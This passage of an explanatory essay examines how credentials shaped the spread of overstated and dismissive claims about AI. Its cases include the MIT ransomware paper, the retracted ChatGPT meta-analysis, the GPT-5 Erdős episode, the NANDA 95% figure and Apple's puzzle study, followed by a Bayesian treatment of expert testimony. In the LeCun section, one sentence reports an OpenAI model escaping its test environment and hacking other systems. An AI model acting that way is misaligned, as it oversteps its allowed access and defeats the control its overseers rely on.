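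At least some of the outlets that spread the claim, including the *Journal* and the technology site The Decoder, also reported the correction. The paper provides no evidence either way about whether AI can help materials scientists.

### MIT's name on a ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven." Two of the four authors belonged to a research group at MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

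The body of the paper made a slightly different claim, attributing 80.83% of the attacks recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI", according to the extracts in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. That phrase describes the attackers rather than the attacks, so a gang that used a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes could count. The distinction was already lost when MIT Sloan published a blog post headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

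The trade press then strengthened the claim again. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025), a security blogger, directed readers to MIT to download the report. Sivesind named Safe Security alongside the university but left readers to work out that a security vendor benefits from frightening figures about attacks.

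The report's evidence was poor. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the advisories the researchers cited from the US government's cybersecurity agency mentions AI. Techzine reported that critics couldn't tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved in an attack, and that some of the malware in the report had been inactive for years.

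Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to such attacks for a living, was the most prominent critic. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that attackers still mostly get in through stolen passwords or unpatched devices. This is good evidence of how they break in, but weaker evidence of what they use AI for before or afterwards, so it doesn't provide a better figure.

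MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025, and MIT Sloan gave the blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar, in *Well, that is awkward*, and other outlets reported the withdrawal, again with MIT's name in the headline. Someone who missed those reports and went back to the source would have found the paper gone and the blog post retitled, but neither change shows that the figure was unsupported.

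### A journal mistaken for *Nature*

The credential itself can be wrong. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They concluded that using ChatGPT raised students' learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, a very large effect in education.

That journal belongs to Springer Nature, which also publishes *Nature*, and its articles appear on *Nature*'s website. Four days after publication, the investor Tunguz (2025) told his readers about a meta-analysis "published in Nature". Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards, copied part of the abstract and credited it "From Nature". Both mistakenly credited the paper to one of the most prestigious journals in science instead of the much less prestigious one that published it.

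People opened the now-retracted paper on ChatGPT in education almost 400,000 times within a month, according to Ben Williamson, who researches digital education at the University of Edinburgh. He told 404 Media that "very influential individuals" had helped spread it by sharing it as evidence for AI in schools (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*). Educational technology companies also promoted it.

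Williamson criticised the paper publicly within a month. Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, followed with a detailed critique. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they found that Wang and Fan had included a study that was already retracted and several that they had mislabelled, and that many of the 51 studies hadn't properly controlled for other influences on learning. They also found that, even if the data were accepted as correct, the paper's own chart implied an effect of about 0.5 rather than 0.867.

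The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to the retraction notice, which De Martin (2026) reproduced on a mailing list, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic raised the concerns, and Wang and Fan hadn't replied to the journal.

Coverage of the retraction repeated the wrong credential. 404 Media first headlined its story *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, then changed the headline to attribute the retraction to the publisher. Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* still called it a *Nature* paper. Its author, who follows AI in education closely, took a week to notice the retraction and called it "barely a whisper". The *Nature* name may at least have helped news of the retraction spread, since few editors would cover a retraction from a journal most readers have never heard of.

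It is still unclear whether AI helps students learn. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published by Code Acts in Education, Williamson describes a review by František Bartoš and colleagues of almost 70 meta-analyses on the question. The reviewers thought it plausible that AI helps, but found the research too weak to support any recommendation to schools. A reader who believed Wang and Fan therefore has reason to be unsure again, but not to conclude that ChatGPT is useless.

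### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems for others to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and records any known solutions.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

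Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom's site had listed as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Sellke's wording was therefore accurate, but Weil had presented a useful literature search as ten mathematical discoveries.

Like other company executives, Weil had inside knowledge and a product to promote, but readers couldn't tell from his job title whether he had checked the solutions. Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website, though he had no impressive title in this story.

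The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers echoed Weil's claim. A post by one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, had 100,000 views, according to Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI, called the episode "embarrassing". Bubeck deleted his post the next day and said people had misunderstood him. Weil also deleted his post.

Because the correction came so quickly, news outlets such as Sherwood News reported the claim and the rebuttal together, and anyone who first heard the claim through those stories also learned of the rebuttal. Some of the coverage went too far the other way. The Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

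A misdescribed literature search was poor evidence about whether AI could do original mathematics. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that about a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be ten years". Inside Story notes that AI systems of the time were already fairly good at reading medical images. That was a reason to expect progress, but it didn't make his timetable obvious.

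Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton's credentials were far more relevant to whether AI would learn to diagnose disease from scans, a question in his own field, than to whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists. The second question also depended on much else, including radiologists' other work and how many scans doctors order, but Hinton answered both in the same few sentences.

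His words seem to have influenced some people's careers. A doctor writing in The New Republic recalls that the late 2010s were full of articles about the end of radiology, and knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. This evidence is anecdotal, and those people may have had other reasons as well.

Ten years on, radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055, according to a study quoted in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

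These figures show that the advice was bad. They are much weaker evidence about the prediction, because even if AI read scans better than people, hospitals could still need radiologists for other work. Radiologists do use AI, and in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), one at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, describes a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Such a tool may even increase demand for her work if faster readings lead doctors to order more scans. CNN's sources also attribute the demand for radiologists to an ageing population.

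Journalists have corrected this forecast many times, but they often give Hinton a credential he didn't have when he made it. CNN introduces the 2016 remark as coming from a "Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist", although he won the prize in 2024. The people who changed careers in the late 2010s were listening to a leading AI researcher who had not yet won it. Mentioning the prize makes the story of his mistake more striking, and may lead readers to overestimate how much the prize contributed to the forecast's influence.

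### Why some corrections came faster

The Erdős claim lasted about a day, while Wang and Fan's paper stood for almost a year. How easily an outsider could check each claim probably mattered more than the speaker's fame. Fame doesn't explain the difference, since Weil had a much more powerful employer than Wang and Fan, two education researchers in Hangzhou. Bloom could look up the papers GPT-5 had found. Elkan had to argue from what he knew of the industry, because no outsider could see Toner-Rodgers's data. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic could check most of what they needed, but had to wait for a journal.

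Who can withdraw a claim also matters. Weil could delete his own post in seconds. MIT could only ask the repository hosting Toner-Rodgers's paper to mark it as withdrawn, because the repository's rules let only authors submit withdrawal requests and he hadn't submitted one.

An official correction often fails to reach the places that repeated the claim. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English-language Wikipedia, and 71.6% of them initially needed repair. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached warnings or other notices to 79, but other scientists kept citing these papers at about the same rate as the 70 with no notice. If specialists miss a retraction, newspaper readers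 are unlikely to hear about it, and experiments suggest that some would keep relying on the claim even if they knew.

### What the cases can show

The five claims in this section were chosen because they became well known, turned out to be unsupported or badly wrong, and came with an impressive name, so they aren't evidence that the name caused the spread. The selection misses inflated claims by unknown researchers that nobody repeated, which leave no record to study, and sound claims by famous researchers, whose spread is rarely written about.

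Each claim also appealed to people for reasons other than credentials. Dugan and Lahart describe an "insatiable" hunger for data on AI at work, and Toner-Rodgers seemed to have exactly the data economists wanted. Companies selling AI to schools had good reason to share Wang and Fan's paper, whichever journal published it. A claim to have solved ten Erdős problems would have been news from almost any credible source.

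The cases are better evidence about how claims change. Sellke's "listed as open" became Weil's "previously unsolved", attackers who use AI became AI-powered attacks, and one journal's name was replaced with another's. Anyone can confirm these changes by comparing the texts, but the cases don't show how often such changes happen.

To find out whether credentials help inflated claims spread, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing how widely they spread. They could take every AI paper posted in a given month, have specialists grade the evidence without seeing the authors' names or institutions, and count the news coverage over the following year. Famous universities may do more interesting work, so more coverage of their papers wouldn't be strong evidence that credentials matter. The evidence would be stronger if a famous name increased coverage most among the papers with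 the lowest grades.

The confusion over *Nature* makes an easier comparison possible. Hundreds of people shared Wang and Fan's paper on social media, and some presumably named the right journal. Researchers could compare how widely people reshared posts that credited *Nature*, posts that credited *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, and posts that named no journal, among accounts with similar numbers of followers. The paper and its claim would be the same in every post, but people who credit *Nature* may also write livelier posts, which could explain some of the difference in resharing.

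Hinton's Nobel Prize could provide another test. Yoshua Bengio has also warned about AI for years and shared the Turing Award with Hinton, but didn't share the Nobel. If the prize itself influences reporters, coverage of Hinton's statements about AI should have risen more than coverage of Bengio's after October 2024. With only two people to compare, though, a single widely read interview could change the result.

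A randomised test would give the most convincing evidence of whether credentials help inflated claims spread. Some news sites already show different headlines for the same story to different readers and keep the one that draws more clicks. A site could show half its readers "MIT study" and the other half "study" in the headlines of a series of AI stories, then compare how often each group opened and shared them. Reporters would have to check the stories as carefully as usual so that the site didn't publish anything false. The test would measure spread rather than belief, so the researchers would also need to ask a sample of readers whether they believed the claims.

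## What part have credentials played in the spread of dismissive claims about AI?

Impressive names have also accompanied claims that AI doesn't work, can't reason or poses no danger. The best-known examples come from a university project, a technology company, a famous linguist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Like the inflated claims, these cases were recorded because they were famous, so we can't tell from them how common such claims are.

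### The 95% figure

In August 2025, the report *The GenAI Divide* put the share of organisations "getting zero return" from generative AI at 95%. It came from NANDA, a project at MIT's Media Lab that was designing ways for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work together online. Two of the four authors worked at MIT, and the other two were a Microsoft product manager and a start-up founder.

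The researchers did 52 interviews, surveyed 153 people and looked at 300 AI projects. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains where the 95% came from. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put a tool into use. To count as a success, a tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months.

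Four in five organisations never ran a pilot, so they couldn't have had one fail. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded, even though a tool that broke even counted as a failure. The 95% figure also left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which staff at more than 90% of the companies used regularly for work.

Wiblin's figure of a quarter is uncertain too. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, they represent about three successes in ten pilots, and a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 11% to 60%. The summary published with Wiblin's episode also misstates "staff at over 90% of companies" as "over 90% of staff".

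The report reached a wide audience on 18 August through a *Fortune* story by Estrada (2025), headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) lists later headlines, including "MIT Reveals That 95 Percent of AI Pilots Fail" in *Inc.* and "95% of Enterprise AI Fails" in *Forbes*. The 95% figure referred to organisations without a return, but the headlines applied it to failed pilots or to enterprise AI in general. The *Fortune* and *Inc.* headlines also attributed the report to MIT, although it came from a project with two MIT researchers.

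The confusion between organisations and pilots was already in the report, which the news story *The warning signs the AI bubble is about to burst* quotes as stating that "just 5pc of integrated AI pilots" were producing millions in value. Few reporters could have checked the figure. According to Wiblin, the report wasn't publicly available when the *Fortune* story spread, and the link led to a form that asked for personal details. Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, describes filling in the form and getting no reply. Anyone who couldn't get the report had little to go on except MIT's name.

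On 19 August the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.4%. Nvidia lost 3.5% and the data company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune (2025). Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, reported that the MIT figure appeared to have set off part of the fall. Sam Altman had also just suggested that investors might be in a bubble, and one day's prices can't show how much each contributed.

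Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, points out that earlier surveys had similar results but did not alarm investors. In 2023, the consultancy Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. MIT's name could explain the difference, but Kahn thinks investors in August 2025 were already looking for reasons to sell.

Kahn also noted that the researchers blamed a "learning gap" more than the quality of the AI models. Anyone who took the headline as a verdict on what AI can do drew a conclusion that the report didn't support.

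NANDA stood to gain from the figure. The report recommended the kind of agent technology its authors were developing, and Wiblin found no disclosure of this interest. A dismissive claim about current AI tools can help sell their replacements, though readers may assume that a speaker who criticises AI isn't selling any.

MIT has since removed the report from its website, and in December 2025 its media office described it as unpublished and not peer-reviewed. The pilots mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about today's tools.

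### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) was a more careful paper, and it carried Apple's name. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. A program checked every move.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take seven and eight take 255. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

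The models, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles. Beyond a certain size, their accuracy fell to almost zero, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also wrote less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method in advance didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days with three main objections:

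- A full list of moves for a large tower is longer than the models can write.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it.
- The same models could write a short program that solves a tower of 15 disks.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (short chunks of text) per move, a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to save space, but that alone doesn't explain the errors Shojaee and colleagues report with eight disks, where the first wrong move came after about 40 moves.

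The objection about programs raises the question of what counts as solving a problem. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure step by step, and they compared using tools to taking a calculator into a maths exam. An employer who needs a problem solved would care more about the program.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it ten attempts at each size. Once the study removed the impossible versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, though these used a boat that holds four, which makes them easy at any size. The model also did well with a boat that holds two, including on the three-pair puzzle where Apple's researchers had reported a collapse.

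The Tower of Hanoi result held up much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't be the obstacle, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Apple's researchers were therefore right that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. Neither study tested later models.

The paper's conclusion went further than this result, suggesting that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though it also acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. *The Guardian*'s headline said that "advanced AI" suffers a "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems, without mentioning that these were puzzles involving stacks of disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe how critics then treated the paper as conclusive evidence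 that the models can't reason at all.

Neither side's credentials help much in judging the dispute. Shojaee did the work as an intern at Apple, which competes with some of the companies whose models the team tested. Lawsen credits Claude, one of the criticized models, with writing most of the reply. The useful evidence came from people who reran the puzzles.

### Chomsky on ChatGPT

Noam Chomsky is probably the most famous linguist alive, and in March 2023 the *New York Times* put his name in the headline of an essay he wrote with two colleagues. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, because they can't tell the possible from the impossible. They wrote that artificial general intelligence "cannot" arrive while such programs dominate the field.

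A Fortune (2023) story published the same day introduced Chomsky as "among the most influential contemporary linguists and philosophers". It also softened the claim, reporting that the technology "might never" match the human brain's capacity for original thought.

Most of the essay is philosophical, but it makes at least two checkable claims. The first concerns the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means other people can't reason with John. Chomsky and colleagues expected a program might take it to mean John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means John ate something.

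They don't seem to have tested the sentence about John on ChatGPT, since the essay reproduces a conversation with it about the ethics of making Mars habitable but no answer about John. Today's leading chatbots interpret the sentence correctly and can explain its grammar. This example may have been in their training data, but they can also interpret new sentences of the same kind, such as "The goalkeeper is too far away to throw to".

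The second statement is that these programs learn human languages and languages no human could learn "with equal facility". Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small language models on English and on artificial languages, some with shuffled words and others with rules that depend on counting words. The models learned English more easily, which is evidence against the claim, though not conclusive because they were much smaller than ChatGPT.

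The evidence is even stronger against the idea that such programs can't distinguish the possible from the impossible. AI models have now produced important new mathematical proofs, which establish that something must be true or can't be.

Chomsky and colleagues were right that a child learns grammar from very little data, which is one important difference from language models, which still train on vastly more text than any child hears. It also remains open whether a program that gives a correct explanation understands it, since none of its answers can settle that.

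Chomsky's credential was relevant to grammar but much less so to what neural networks can learn. He also had a reputation at stake, because he is known for the theory that people are born with a universal grammar, and a machine that learns language without one is awkward for that theory. Watumull worked as a director of AI, and his employer may have had an interest too, but it isn't named in the essay's author note.

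### LeCun on the risk from AI

Yann LeCun dismissed a risk of AI rather than an ability. In June 2023 he told the BBC that AI wouldn't take over the world and that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of a threat to humanity was "complete BS". His reason, according to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, is that AI is dumber than a cat because it has no mental model of the world and can't reason or plan.

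*Fortune* used the same credential for opposite views within about two weeks. On 31 May, Pringle (2023) opened *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, a story about Yoshua Bengio's misgivings, by stating that all three godfathers "aren't thrilled" with how the technology is evolving. In mid-June, Fortune (2023) introduced LeCun's optimism with the words "A 'godfather of A.I.' begs to differ". Pringle had apparently attributed his colleagues' opinion to LeCun because all three shared the label.

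The best case for LeCun's view is that humans desire power because they evolved in groups where status helped them survive and have children, and a machine has no such history. Making it more intelligent wouldn't by itself make it want to dominate anyone. Its designers choose what to train it for, and if current systems lack the abilities a dangerous one would need, the designers have time to learn how to control it.

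Hinton and Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, answer him without assuming that machines resemble people. Hinton appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that more control helps to achieve almost any goal. Designers may also fail to instil the goals they intend. Bengio backed a pause in 2023, arguing that people understand very little about what could go wrong with very powerful systems.

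LeCun's claim needed more evidence than Hinton's. Hinton called the end of humanity "not inconceivable", which requires only that nobody has ruled it out. To justify "complete BS", LeCun needed good evidence that people will be able to control systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, and nobody had such evidence. His claim was therefore dismissive, whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

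His supporting claim that AI can't reason is hard to reconcile with the mathematics AI has since produced, though he may still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly. The main disagreement is unresolved. An OpenAI model has since escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, an incident that Engagious described to its focus groups. The escape is evidence that designers don't always stay in control, though it was far from threatening humanity.

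In 2023, Bengio judged that the AI systems of the time were nowhere near posing an existential risk, according to Digital Trends. That sceptical judgement has held up. LeCun presumably agreed, so their views on the systems people were using were closer than the headlines implied.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made these remarks, and Meta stood to lose from strict regulation. He accused people who warned of extinction of fear-mongering to capture regulators. In late 2025 he left to found a company that develops an alternative to language models, which gives him a new reason to stress their limits.

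### Do dismissive claims get less scrutiny?

No study seems to have measured whether people scrutinise dismissive claims about AI less than inflated ones. Dismissive claims may get less scrutiny because doubting a new technology can look prudent and much of the coverage of AI is cautious in tone. But AI companies have the staff and money to rebut claims that their products don't work, and the public can often check such claims by trying the product.

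Critics responded quickly to the two dismissive claims from 2025. Lawsen's reply to Apple's paper is dated 10 June, the same month the paper came out. Kahn raised NANDA's possible motive three days after Estrada's story, and Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, had questioned the findings by the time Futuriom wrote about them that month. These responses were slower than the one-day correction of OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, but faster than the public criticism of Wang and Fan's paper on ChatGPT in education.

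Quick criticism didn't stop the 95% figure from spreading. Wiblin was still correcting it six months later, and says he also called it "the MIT study" at first. An inflated figure spread just as widely that autumn, if Romero's account is right. *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes how people shared the NANDA report in August and then, in October, a Wharton report that 75% of businesses were already seeing a positive return from generative AI. The two figures needn't conflict, because a company can make some money from AI without the marked effect that NANDA required. Romero's account suggests that people shared whichever number they liked, which would leave both dismissive and inflated claims under-scrutinised.

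MIT's responses to these papers are weak evidence of a double standard. When MIT disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper on materials discovery, it explained that the paper was influencing discussions of AI even though no journal had published it. The same was true of the NANDA report, but MIT doesn't seem to have issued a similar statement about it. However, MIT doubted that Toner-Rodgers's data were genuine, which is much more serious than a badly calculated percentage. MIT also withdrew the ransomware paper quietly, even though that paper made an inflated claim.

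Dismissive claims may be checked less often in later years because they often have no deadline. Hinton gave radiologists five years, or perhaps ten, so journalists knew when to return to his forecast. Chomsky and colleagues wrote "cannot" in their 2023 essay, so editors had no set date to revisit it. Later events aren't grounds for retracting an essay, either, so readers who find it online today see the original text.

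To test whether journalists apply a double standard, researchers could send some of them a small, badly documented survey in which 95% of AI pilots fail, send others the same survey with 95% succeeding, and count how many in each group ask about the sample or who paid for it. Half the copies of each version could carry a famous university's name, to test whether the name discourages questions more when the result is bad for AI.

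## How much should a credential count as evidence about AI?

How much a credential should change people's beliefs can differ from how much it does. In probability theory, the amount a piece of testimony should change a reader's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader should multiply their prior odds for the claim by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the testimony should not change their opinion, however famous the speaker is.

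### What one quotation is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system can prepare a small company's accounts without serious errors. An independent expert then says that it can. Experts like this one endorse such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. Out of 100 such claims, the expert would endorse 18 of the 20 that are true and 24 of the 80 that are false. So 18 of the 42 endorsed claims are true, and the reader should raise the probability to 43%.

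The head of the company that sells the system would endorse the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The endorsement therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only from about 20% to 25%.

The table adds some other speakers, including a habitual sceptic who almost always says no.

| Testimony | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
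|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert says yes | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Company chief says yes | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Habitual sceptic says yes | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
| Independent expert says no | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Company chief says no | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 4% |
| Habitual sceptic says no | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |

The sceptic's denial and the chief's praise are very weak evidence, because each speaker would probably say the same thing even if the opposite were true. But the sceptic's agreement that the claim is true is stronger evidence than the independent expert's, and the chief's denial is almost as strong as the expert's. Actual readers are less consistent. They sometimes treat a declared interest as fraud and sometimes overlook it.

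A reporter's choice of whom to quote can remove most of the value of an independent expert's opinion as evidence. If a reporter asks five independent experts of the first kind, at least one will almost certainly say yes if the claim is true, but there is still an 83% chance that at least one will if it is false. Quoting one who said yes should therefore raise the probability that the claim is true only to 23%, less than the company chief's praise would. If the reporter quotes one who said no, the probability should fall to about 9% instead of 3%.

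The reporter could avoid this by giving the count. If four of the five said yes, the probability should rise to 74%. If only three did, it should fall to 12% despite the majority, because these experts rarely deny a true claim.

A vague label also gives the reader less information. If half the people a newspaper calls "an expert" resemble the independent expert and half resemble the company chief, a yes from "an expert" should raise a reader's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 32%. The final estimate depends on the initial one too. A reader who gave the claim only a 2% chance should move to about 6% after the independent expert says yes.

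These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI professors or executives. A reader can still make a rough guess from how often the person makes similar claims. If someone has called each of a company's last six products a breakthrough, the same claim about the seventh has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Choosing between experts

What else can a reader use when two experts disagree? The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose:

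- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and other formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so a doctorate is good evidence only if the examiners' field is reliable.

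The arguments themselves are hard for a novice to use because only a specialist can check most of the premises. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a practised debater can look well informed without being so. Two quotations in a news story don't give readers even this evidence.

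Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. What matters is whether the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

combined ratio = (first expert's ratio) × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

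In the accounting example, two independent experts who both say yes have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the probability from 20% to 69%. If the second expert only repeats the first, the last term is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. If the second expert does some checking but usually agrees with the first, 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, the probability rises only to 47%. Three AI researchers who have all read the same company's blog post are probably closer to this last case than to full independence.

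Two experts can be independent in Goldman's sense even if one starts from the other's reasons. The second expert may look for mistakes the first missed and end up agreeing. That agreement is some evidence for the claim because the second expert could have found an error.

To show how interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so the gap may not all be bias. A reader who can't tell which explanation is right should still give less weight to a favourable report from a company.

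A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. If so, asking more members of the field doesn't help. Researchers who build AI and those who study its dangers can both raise money more easily if people think AI will be powerful, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it first seems.

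Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. Ordinary Americans seem to place more weight on credentials. In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues*, Johnson (2022) asked them to rate 22 ways of telling which group of disputing scientists was right. They rated the scientists' experience, the quality of their research and their credentials highest overall, though what people say they value may differ from what sways them.

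The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the speakers won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief. That worry is fair when the speakers are two professors whom the reader knows only from a news story, but it seems too pessimistic when one speaker sells the product or when the reader can look up the speakers' old predictions.

### Which field is the relevant one?

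Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical studies found no such effects. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment outside his own field. His chemistry prize was good evidence that his opinions on chemical bonds were reliable, but it provided very little evidence about how often he would endorse a medical treatment that didn't work.

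Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. An expert needs enough of the evidence on those questions and enough skill to interpret it. Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields hybridized questions. A specialist in one of those fields can easily trespass on such a question without noticing.

Different claims about AI require different expertise to judge. Judging whether a system can prepare accounts *today* mainly requires test results, and the skills of people who evaluate AI and people who audit accounts. A machine-learning professor who hasn't seen any results has some of those skills but lacks the evidence.

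A forecast for 2028 also requires knowledge of how fast the systems are improving and some skill at forecasting, which a doctorate in computer science doesn't teach. Whether firms will then employ fewer accountants depends largely on costs, regulation and what clients want, so an economist or the head of an accounting firm may know more about it than the engineer who built the system.

Ballantyne advises experts facing a hybridized question to learn the other field or stop giving confident answers. They can also make a conditional claim. An AI researcher might predict that software will match accountants' error rates by 2028 and leave the effect on jobs to others. An economist might say what would happen to accountants' jobs if the software got that good.

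Experts who trespass on another field might argue that it has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. As an example of skills carrying over, he describes a classic experiment in which boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But the two shooting tasks were similar, and Ballantyne argues that skills transfer less easily between fields and that experts often don't realise when the transfer has failed.

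Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think experts who make claims outside their field can justify doing so by their relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. This defence works only if they also know whose opinions to take seriously. A computer scientist who discusses AI's effect on jobs after reading the labour economists, and says where they disagree, is more believable than one who reasons from the technology alone.

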